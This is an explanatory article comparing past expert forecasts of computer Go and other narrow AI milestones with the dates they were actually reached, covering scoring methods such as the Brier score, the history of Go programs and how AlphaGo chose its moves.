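# Expert forecasts of Go and other narrow AI milestones compared with when they arrived

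## What a narrow AI milestone is and how a forecast of one is scored

A narrow AI milestone is a specified task on which an artificial intelligence (AI) system either reaches a stated level or does not. Examples include beating the best players of the board game Go, folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, and composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. Researchers and professional forecasters have predicted dates for many such tasks, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Broader forecasts, such as when machines will do every job better than people, cannot be checked yet, which is much of the reason for studying the narrow ones. Levermore (2023), who scored a large set of narrow forecasts, thought their accuracy was somewhat informative about the same experts' longer-range forecasts, but warned that skill at forecasting the near term may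 not carry over to the distant future.

Go is the standard example. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015 and one of the world's best in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) called the earlier win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Whether the old forecasts were that wrong depends on exactly what each forecaster was predicting.

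### Go and why it resisted the methods of chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to an enemy stone or connected group removes it from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professional ranks are much closer together, and two or three stones generally make up for the whole difference between 1 dan and 9 dan. A program that needs four stones against a 9-dan professional is therefore probably still weaker than any professional.

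A classical chess program searches possible moves to some depth and scores each position it reaches. The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed this design in 1950. His scoring formula added up material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). IBM's Deep Blue used a much-enhanced version of the design to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it evaluated 200 million positions per second.

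Both parts of the design have problems in Go. If a player has b legal moves at each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about b^d possible games. Silver and colleagues put b at 35 and d at 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go, which gives about 10^123 games of chess and 10^360 of Go. No computer can search all of chess either, but chess programs can stop looking early because they have a decent scoring formula, and nobody could write one for Go. All the stones are alike, so counting material is of little use, and the worth of a stone may depend on a fight that breaks out fifty moves later on the other side of the board. Even professionals cannot say clearly what makes one position better than another, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic study of game programs.

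Go programs designed like chess programs stalled at amateur level. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that they were generally below 6 kyu in 2006. Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, was introduced that year, and by 2015 the best programs had reached roughly amateur 6 dan.

### How the wording moves the date

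"A computer beats a Go professional" can mean several things, and they came true years apart.

| Wording of the milestone | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a 9-dan professional with four handicap stones | 2012 | The program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki |
| Beat a professional on even terms | October 2015 | AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 |
| Beat one of the world's best players on even terms | March 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
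| Beat the top-ranked player on even terms | May 2017 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 |
| Beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore found no public result |

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2008 that programs would be beating 9-dan professionals by 2013. The forecast was correct if handicap games count and about three years too early if they do not. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. For Go, they would have to specify the opponent, handicap, match length, deadline and board size, though a forecast made in a remark to a journalist may include none of these. Board size matters because programs had won games against professionals on a 9-by-9 board well before 2015.

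People can disagree about when a program reached even "the level of the best human" at Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017 rather than the date of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo's three straight wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 do not prove that it was the stronger player overall, but DeepMind's October version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This assumes that playing strength adds up along a single scale, as chess and Go ratings do, and the reasoning is hard to fault if that is true. Someone who considers a match win over a player of Lee's standing sufficient would still choose March 2016.

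The last row of the table comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a poll of machine learning researchers. According to a note to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. Limiting a system to Lee's number of games cuts its practice by a factor of 2,000. This makes the milestone about learning from little experience, but a reader who sees only a short label such as "beat humans at Go" will think AlphaGo had already reached it.

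### Feasible, achieved, made public

AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, not when anyone would do it. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs in the field could complete it in under a year if it chose to try. Nobody observes feasibility directly. If such a lab starts work in December and finishes the following October, the task was already feasible in December, but outsiders find out ten months later at the earliest. If no lab tries, they may never find out. A Go program limited to 50,000 practice games, for example, has no obvious customer, so the absence of such a program may reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of means.

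Secrecy adds a further delay. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui between 5 and 9 October 2015, but DeepMind didn't disclose the match until 27 January 2016. Anyone who checked the public record on 31 December 2015 would have wrongly concluded that no program had beaten a professional on even terms.

Levermore dealt with both problems with a rule of thumb that treated a task as feasible at a given date if a lab had publicly achieved it by one year later. He rightly called this conservative, because a public success proves that a task was feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Any error from this source therefore makes milestones look later than they were, and forecasts look earlier by comparison.

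### Median dates and the two framings

A careful forecaster gives the probability that the milestone will have happened by each future date, rather than picking a single year. The median date is the date at which this probability reaches 50%.

Filling in a probability for every year would be tedious, so survey designers ask for three points on the curve, in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given three probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years framing, they are given three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and say how likely the event is within each. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their paper on the 2016 survey, that the two framings are logically equivalent, but the answers differed. Researchers given fixed probabilities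 gave a median answer of 10 years for an even chance of a Top 40 song by a machine, while those given fixed years put the chance within 10 years at only 27.5%.

AI Impacts reported that asking about fixed years consistently produced later forecasts than asking about fixed probabilities. Levermore questioned whether the effect was consistent, because among ten of the tasks he found later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. That sample is small, but it still leans towards later forecasts. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that either framing gives more accurate answers, so they weighted both equally. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves into an aggregate forecast. The years in their paper's abstract, such as 2026 for a high-school essay, are the median dates of these aggregate forecasts.

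The fitted curves all eventually reach 100%, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) noted of the same method in their own survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*. The curves therefore cannot represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never happen. The framing effect also persisted in the 2023 survey, which kept the definition of feasible. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the predicted wait for machines able to outperform people at every task was 17 years under fixed probabilities and 34 under fixed years. When two wordings of one question produce a gap that large, it is hard to read much into a forecast that missed by three or four years.

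### Scoring

The easiest test of a forecast is whether the event came before or after the median date, but this is a weak test. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten events given a 10% chance happens. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about half of all milestones arrive before their median dates, so one early arrival is little evidence of poor calibration.

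A long run of early arrivals is better evidence than a single one. If ten milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more of them come early only about 5% of the time. But AI milestones are seldom independent. One advance in language models can make milestones in essays, songs and computer code all arrive early, so ten early arrivals may reflect only two or three separate advances.

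The Brier score makes use of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Three invented forecasts show how the scoring works.

| Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
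|---|---|---|
| 90% | It happens | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | It does not | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 10% | It happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The three gaps add up to 1.07, and the Brier score is a third of that, about 0.36. Levermore gives scores of 0 for complete and correct certainty, 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. The invented forecaster did worse than random, mostly because of the forecast in the last line. If that event had not happened, the score would have been 0.09. But events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten, so a Brier score from a handful of forecasts deserves little trust.

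Good calibration alone does not guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose that ten of twenty milestones arrive by some date. A forecaster who gave each milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, because the forecasts did not distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones. A second forecaster gave 90% to ten milestones, of which nine arrived, and 10% to the other ten, of which one arrived. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

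The spread of a forecast matters in the same way. Suppose two people in 2006 both gave 2020 as their median date for an even-terms win over one of the best Go players. One was very sure of that date and gave only a 3% chance of a win by the end of 2016. The other was much less sure and gave 35%. Both medians were four years too late. For a win by the end of 2016, the confident forecaster's squared gap is 0.94 and the less certain one's is 0.42. Comparing the median dates does not show that the less certain forecaster understood the situation better.

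Scoring a forecast at a single cut-off date also has a flaw, which Zhang and colleagues call the close call. If someone thought an event likely by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast gets the same bad score as one that was wrong by decades. A whole curve gives a probability for every date, so a scorer can average the squared gap over many dates, and missing by a week then barely affects the score.

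The curve also helps with censoring, the gap in a record where events have not happened yet and their dates are unknown. If a milestone has a median forecast of 2049 and no system has reached it by December 2026, nobody can yet call the forecast early or late. But a scorer can still use the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by then. A probability of 20% gives a squared gap of 0.04, and 80% gives 0.64. Counting only milestones that have arrived biases the tally towards those that came early.

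## What people predicted for computer Go before 2016

Most forecasts about Go before 2016 were remarks to journalists or asides in articles, and hardly any included a probability. Some were about beating a professional, which AlphaGo did in October 2015, and others were about beating the world's best players, one of whom AlphaGo beat in March 2016.

### Forecasts from the 1990s

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut, a Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, added that it might take even longer. He reasoned that programs played so badly that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat all of them within a few months. In a 2016 article reprinted by Deccan Herald, the journalist who had interviewed him wrote that the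 forecast had been the prevailing wisdom at the time. Hut conceded that he had been "way off".

He was right about the programs of 1997. In July of that year, the professional Janice Kim played HandTalk, one of the strongest, at an AI conference in Providence, Rhode Island. David Mechner's *All Systems Go* (1998) reports that the audience laughed in disbelief when they saw the program's 25 handicap stones on the board. Kim won anyway, according to the match list on computer-go.info, a website about Go programs.

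Other people looked at the same programs and expected a much shorter wait. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that it was unlikely to happen soon, but it implies a median date before 2020, about eighty years earlier than Hut's. The market's forecast has a squared error of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. This is only one forecast, but it is some evidence that Hut's estimate of a century was not the consensus in 1997.

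David Levy, a chess master who worked on game-playing programs, correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. From then on he kept saying that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035, as he recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. He cited the number of possible moves and the difficulty strong players have in explaining why one position is better than another. He reasoned that programmers were unlikely to make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from experts. His argument assumes that a program can become strong only with knowledge that people can put into words.

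### The Ing prize

A Taiwanese foundation set up by Ing Chang-Ki, a patron of Go, ran an annual tournament for Go programs from the mid-1980s. The winning program then played young trainee professionals, who were about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. The program started with a large handicap, and the prize grew as the handicap shrank.

| Handicap | Prize in Taiwanese dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
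| 17 stones | 100,000 | Goliath won it in 1991 |
| 15 stones | 150,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 13 stones | 200,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 11 stones | 250,000 | HandTalk won it in 1997 |
| 9 stones | 400,000 | Unclaimed |
| None, best of seven games | 40,000,000 | Unclaimed |

The top prize was worth more than US$1 million, but accounts differ on what a program had to do to win it. Computer-go.info describes games without a handicap against the trainees, while Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, lists a top professional as the opponent. The second task is much harder, but no program came near either. The press page for the 1998 event, computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), predicted "little prospect" of a program reaching the required strength for at least ten years. This was correct. The winning programs of 1998, 1999 and 2000 each lost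 all three of their games with a nine-stone handicap, and the offer lapsed in 2000. Six years later the Taipei Times (2006) reported that no program had yet come close.

On the prize ladder, programs went from needing a 17-stone handicap against the trainees in 1991 to needing 11 stones in 1997, a gain of one stone a year. At that rate, they would have reached even games with the trainees in about 2008. But progress stalled at nine stones, and Zen did not beat an amateur of roughly the trainees' strength in an even game until March 2014, at a tournament in Japan.

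Handicap results from this period are weak evidence for any trend, because a person who knows a program's weaknesses can do far better against it. In 1995, two of three young champions lost to HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur about ten ranks weaker than those champions, gave HandTalk 17 stones and won. He had played many games looking for its faults, although his commercial copy may also have been weaker than the tournament version. Estimates of rank were no more reliable, and forecasters often disagreed about how strong programs already were. Computer-go.info put the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, whereas *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* rated those of 2006 as generally weaker than 6 kyu.

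### The Tromp–Cook bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach amateur 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher then ranked 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. He wondered whether people would bet on them, and Cook accepted his $1,000 wager that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

Tromp won the bet in London in the last days of December 2010, taking the first four games of a match shortened to seven against the program Many Faces of Go. In a poll on a Go players' forum, in the thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters had picked Tromp and seven had picked the computer. One member, Mike Novack, thought it close to certain that programs would not match a high-ranking professional "any time soon", even after another breakthrough as large as the last one.

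The match was a poor test of what people had told Cook in 1997, though. Cook's question was about a 1-dan program, and Tromp had since improved from 1 kyu to a strong European 2 dan, so beating him took a better program than the question required. The match also went ahead without Zen, which had reached 3 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in 2009. Computer-go.info wrote beforehand that Zen should beat Tromp based on this rating, but Zen's author would not let it take part. Zen did beat Tromp 3–1 in January 2012, about a year after the deadline. A program of 1-dan strength had probably existed for a year or more when Tromp won his bet.

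### Hsu's plan for brute force

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue at IBM, forecast in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", or by October 2017. Unlike most forecasters, he explained how he expected this to happen, with a machine that searched Go the way Deep Blue had searched chess.

His first problem was the number of moves. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, and Go offers about 200 choices at each move. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move once another is known to be better, which reduces the effective number of choices to about the square root of the actual number. Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row and stops searching if the position still looks good for the player. Together, the two techniques cut the effective number to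 about the fourth root, which for 200 choices is a little under 4. Chess with alpha-beta pruning alone has about 6, so by this estimate the Go tree becomes manageable.

The second problem was evaluating positions at the end of the search. To count territory, a program must work out which groups of stones will survive, and Hsu estimated that doing this for a single group could require examining between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A board often has more than ten such groups, and they can affect one another. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a nearby move affected it. Even then, each evaluation might take up to a million times as much computation as in chess.

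He therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Newer chips would provide a factor of 100, running 480 of them in parallel would provide another, and ten years of hardware improvement would provide a third. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

Go programmers were unconvinced. A reply titled *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* argued that Monte Carlo methods were obviously the most promising direction. Hsu thought these methods would play no significant part in a machine that could beat the best players. He was right about the date but wrong about the methods, since AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

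### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The method avoids the evaluation problem by not judging positions. In the simplest version, the program knows only the rules. It plays random games starting with each possible move and compares how often they end in a win. If 73% of the games starting with move A are wins, compared with 54% for move B, A is probably better.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe a cycle of four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time or memory:

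1. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves down the tree of positions examined so far, until it reaches one at the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves to the end of the game.
3. It records the win or loss for every position on the path it took and forgets the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step the program has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. A paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006 gave a rule for this. In a common form of the rule, the program picks the move with the highest value of

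w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of trials of that move, w the number of wins among them, N the number of trials of all moves from that position, and c a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose that one move has won 7 of 10 trials and the only other has won 65 of 100, and that c is 1. The first move has a value of 0.70 + 0.69 = 1.39 and the second has 0.65 + 0.22 = 0.87, so the program tries the first move again. As its trials accumulate, the second term shrinks and the winning rate counts for more. When time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials is a safer choice than one with 7 in 10.

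Monte Carlo tree search allowed Go programs to benefit from faster computers, because more processing power meant more simulated games and stronger play. According to computer-go.info, the best earlier programs gained little or nothing from extra power, so two decades of faster chips had helped them little, if at all. Programmers also found that a little Go knowledge helped, for example in making the simulated moves less random, and by 2012 Zen included a good deal of it.

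### Handicaps against professionals, 2008 to 2015

Under the new method, the handicaps with which programs could beat professionals fell quickly. Computer-go.info lists these wins on the full-sized board:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
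| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones |

Programs improved by five handicap stones between August 2008 and March 2012, then made no further gain for three years. Crazy Stone lost to Cho in March 2015 despite receiving three stones, and Zen lost to Miori Shimosaka, a 2-dan professional, with the same handicap that year.

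These are single games, and programs lost many others at the same handicaps. For instance, Zen lost to Yoda with four stones at the event where Crazy Stone beat him. The hardware also varied, from the 800-node supercomputer that MoGo used in 2008 to the cluster of four PCs that Zen used against Takemiya. John Fairbairn, another member of the forum that discussed Tromp's bet, suspected that some professionals went easy on programs out of politeness. If they did this in the early games, the programs' real gains came later than they appear to in the table.

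Programs were still improving after 2012. In 2014 Zen beat Kenta Sakakura, a very strong amateur with an estimated rank of 8 dan, with a two-stone handicap. But results in the public matches against professionals, which drew the most attention, appeared to plateau.

### Ten more years, in 2014

Just after Crazy Stone beat Yoda, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who wrote it, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." In his *Wired* article, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Levinovitz called the caveat wise and wrote that even ten years might be too optimistic. He found that almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually, while many Go players doubted it.

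In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues, who developed the program Fuego, rated the best Go program as a very strong amateur. They wrote that progress had been slower over the previous few years but that their programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. They gave no date.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and wrote that if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. He did not claim that the trend would continue.

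These statements come closest to a claim that became common after AlphaGo's first win. Google's blog post *AlphaGo* (2016) said experts had predicted it would be at least another ten years before a computer could beat an elite professional. The neuroscientist Christof Koch repeated the figure in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Neither article names the experts, and "at least" ten years is a stronger claim than Coulom's "maybe". The claim may well reflect what people in the field were telling each other, but it's weak evidence of an expert consensus, because Hsu had published a shorter forecast and Fuego's developers had declined to give one.

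Hardly anyone seems to have expected the method to change. In May 2014, a reader of a blog that excerpted Levinovitz's article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The reader added that this would not match the best Go programs. AlphaGo combined both techniques with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Ranks gained and ranks remaining

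It is hard to judge whether ten years was a reasonable extrapolation from the trend, because both the rate of progress and how much programs still had to improve were uncertain.

*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post, lists Zen's ratings on KGS as 1 dan for 2009, 3 dan for 2010, 4 dan for 2011 and 5 dan for 2012. Zen therefore gained four ranks in three years, or 1.33 a year. But computer-go.info has Zen already at 3 dan in 2009, which reduces the gain to two ranks, or 0.67 a year. Bostrom's figure of one rank a year is between these two rates.

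The distance from 5 dan to the top is harder to pin down. Zen had just beaten Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with four stones, and since one stone is worth about one amateur rank, this suggests a gap of four ranks. A second estimate counts two ranks from 5 dan to 7 dan and another three for the whole range of professionals. It then adds two more because, as readers of the blog post argued, a KGS 5 dan was only about as strong as a European 3 dan. That makes seven. The third way is to take the titles at face value, with two steps to amateur 7 dan and nine more to professional 9 dan, for a total of eleven. Starting from 2012, these gaps close in the following years:

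| Gap to the top | 1.33 ranks a year | 1 rank a year | 0.67 ranks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ranks | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
| 7 ranks | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 11 ranks | 2020 | 2023 | 2028 |

The bottom row makes the easy mistake of counting each professional rank as a full amateur rank, which produces forecasts of about a decade. Bostrom put Zen at 6 dan in fast games, which leaves one step to 7 dan and nine professional steps, or ten years at one step a year. He may have reached his forecast of a decade in some other way. The top row is probably too optimistic, since Takemiya was past his best by 2012 and a single win is weak evidence. A careful forecaster in 2012 might have predicted the late 2010s.

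Extrapolating from the handicap record as of March 2012 gives a similar answer. The handicap had fallen by five stones in 3.6 years, or 1.4 stones a year, and at that rate the last four would have gone by early 2015. It was still four stones in March 2014, which lowered the average since 2008 to 0.9 stones a year and moved the projected date for an even game to late 2018. A forecaster who looked only at the two years to March 2014 would have found no progress and could not have projected a date. Coulom's forecast of ten years required just 0.4 stones a year, less than half the average since 2008, so he expected progress to stay slow. He had reason to, because his own program had won with four stones two years running.

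### The forecasts compared

Hsu and Coulom both gave a figure of ten years, but only Hsu's forecast held. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months before Hsu's deadline. Coulom predicted an easier milestone, a win over a professional without a handicap, which came only about 18 months after he spoke. In 2014, when Hsu's forecast still had more than three years to run, Levinovitz cited it as a warning against making predictions.

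Hsu's forecast benefited from its wording, because "within 10 years" covers every date up to the limit. Coulom's "maybe ten years" is closer to a median date, so an early win counts against it. Hsu also deserves less credit than his date alone suggests, because the machine did not use the search he proposed. Coulom's date was less accurate even though he understood the leading method better than almost anyone.

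| Made | Forecaster | Event | Opponent | Implied date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | Levy | No program wins a match | Professional | Not by 1994 | Held |
| After 1994 | Levy | World-champion level | Champion | About 2035 | About 19 years too late |
| 1997 | Hut | A computer "beats humans" | Champion, from the context | 2097 or later | About 80 years too late |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | A computer becomes champion | Champion | 60% before 2020 | Happened |
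| 1997 | Tromp | No program wins a match against him | Amateur | Not before 2011 | Held; Zen won in 2012 |
| 1998 | Computer-go.info | A program wins the top Ing prize | Trainee or top professional | Not before 2008 | Held |
| 2007 | Hsu | World-champion-level machine | Champion | By October 2017 | Held |
| 2014 | Coulom | Win without a handicap | Professional | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
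| 2014 | Bostrom | Win if the trend continues | Champion | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |

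## When Go was won and why the predictions missed

In March 2015 the best Go programs still needed four handicap stones to beat a 9-dan professional. Seven months later AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap. People have attributed the many missed forecasts to DeepMind's new method, its computers and staff, and how imprecise the forecasts were.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, played AlphaGo ten times over five days in October 2015. Five were formal games with an hour of main time, and AlphaGo won them all, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. Fan won two of the five faster informal games. Only the formal games counted, so the match score was 5–0, but the 8–2 record across all ten games is better evidence of how strong the program was.

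Lee Sedol was a much harder opponent than Fan, who was not among the world's top 300 players, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, while Lee was one of the top handful. AlphaGo won the match in Seoul in March 2016 by taking the first three games. Lee won the fourth on 13 March, when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), and lost the fifth. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) marked his 90% forecast that nobody would beat AlphaGo that year as correct, and admitted that the forecast looked easy in retrospect.

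DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Earlier versions had first studied human games, but this one started with only the rules and played against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. DeepMind (2017) gave ratings of about 1,900 to Crazy Stone, 3,100 to the AlphaGo version that beat Fan, 3,700 to the one that beat Lee and 4,800 to the one that beat Ke. *Truth from Zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best human player. No person has a rating near the top two, so those ratings depend on games between programs.

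The size of each miss depends partly on which match counts as the win. The table includes one forecast that Brundage found, made in 2011 by the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita. Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted a superhuman program in four years.

| Forecaster | Implied date | Measured to Fan Hui, October 2015 | Measured to Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Measured to Ke Jie, May 2017 |
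|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2015 | Not the event forecast | 1 year too early | 2 years too early |
| Coulom | March 2024 | 8½ years too late | 8 years too late | 7 years too late |
| Bostrom | About 2024 | Not the event forecast | 8 years too late | 7 years too late |
| Levy | About 2035 | Not the event forecast | 19 years too late | 18 years too late |

The three matches span only 19 months. Choosing between them doubles Yamashita's error but makes little difference to Levy's.

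### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numbers that training adjusts using examples. Given a position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win.

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human players by predicting their moves. The training set, described in a 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues, had about 29 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, the network correctly predicted the human player's move in 57% of positions that were not in its training data. The previous best was 44%.

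To train the network to win rather than just predict human moves, DeepMind had a copy of it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training program made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After one day of training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

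Training the value network was harder. It needed positions labelled with the eventual winner, but when trained on the human games it memorised them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at about 0.23. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the self-trained policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* describe this as the first strong position evaluation function for Go, "previously thought impossible".

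During a game, the search combines both networks. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of trials of all moves from that position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5.

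Suppose the search has made 100 trials from some position. It has tried move A 95 times with an average result of 0.20, and the policy network gives A a probability of 48%. A's bonus is 0.25, so its value is 0.45. The search has tried move B five times with an average of 0.10. B's probability is 6%, which gives it a bonus of 0.50 and a value of 0.60. The search has never tried move C, which has a probability of 0.2% and a value of only 0.10. AlphaGo therefore tries B next. The older formula gave every untried move an infinite bonus, so programs had to try each legal move at least once. AlphaGo can ignore most of the 250 or so moves in a typical position.

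When the search reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search worked better with the policy network that imitated human moves than with the self-trained one, even though the self-trained network was stronger. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-trained network concentrates on a single best move.

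On one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Those two programs had received roughly the same handicap in games against 9-dan professionals, although DeepMind's rules made four stones worth slightly less than usual. Against Fan, DeepMind used a version spread over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, which beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

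### Neural networks in Go before the announcement

Part of this method was public almost a year before Fan's match. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described the network that set the earlier record of 44%. The network consistently beat GNU Go, an older program, and won some games against Fuego. The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a network with 55% accuracy, about the same as a human 6-dan player's. Without searching, it played as well as a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move. Three of the four researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and two of them, Aja Huang and David Silver, later led the AlphaGo paper.

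Uberdude (2016), a member of the Go forum that had followed Tromp's bet, recalled some scepticism there about what 55% accuracy meant for playing strength. The doubt was sensible, since one bad move can lose an otherwise well-played game.

Other teams took up the idea during 2015. One or two researchers at Facebook built a program called darkforest. Brundage reported that its best version reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So small teams were gaining one to three ranks from the new technique around the time DeepMind announced AlphaGo, after several years when the best programs had hardly improved.

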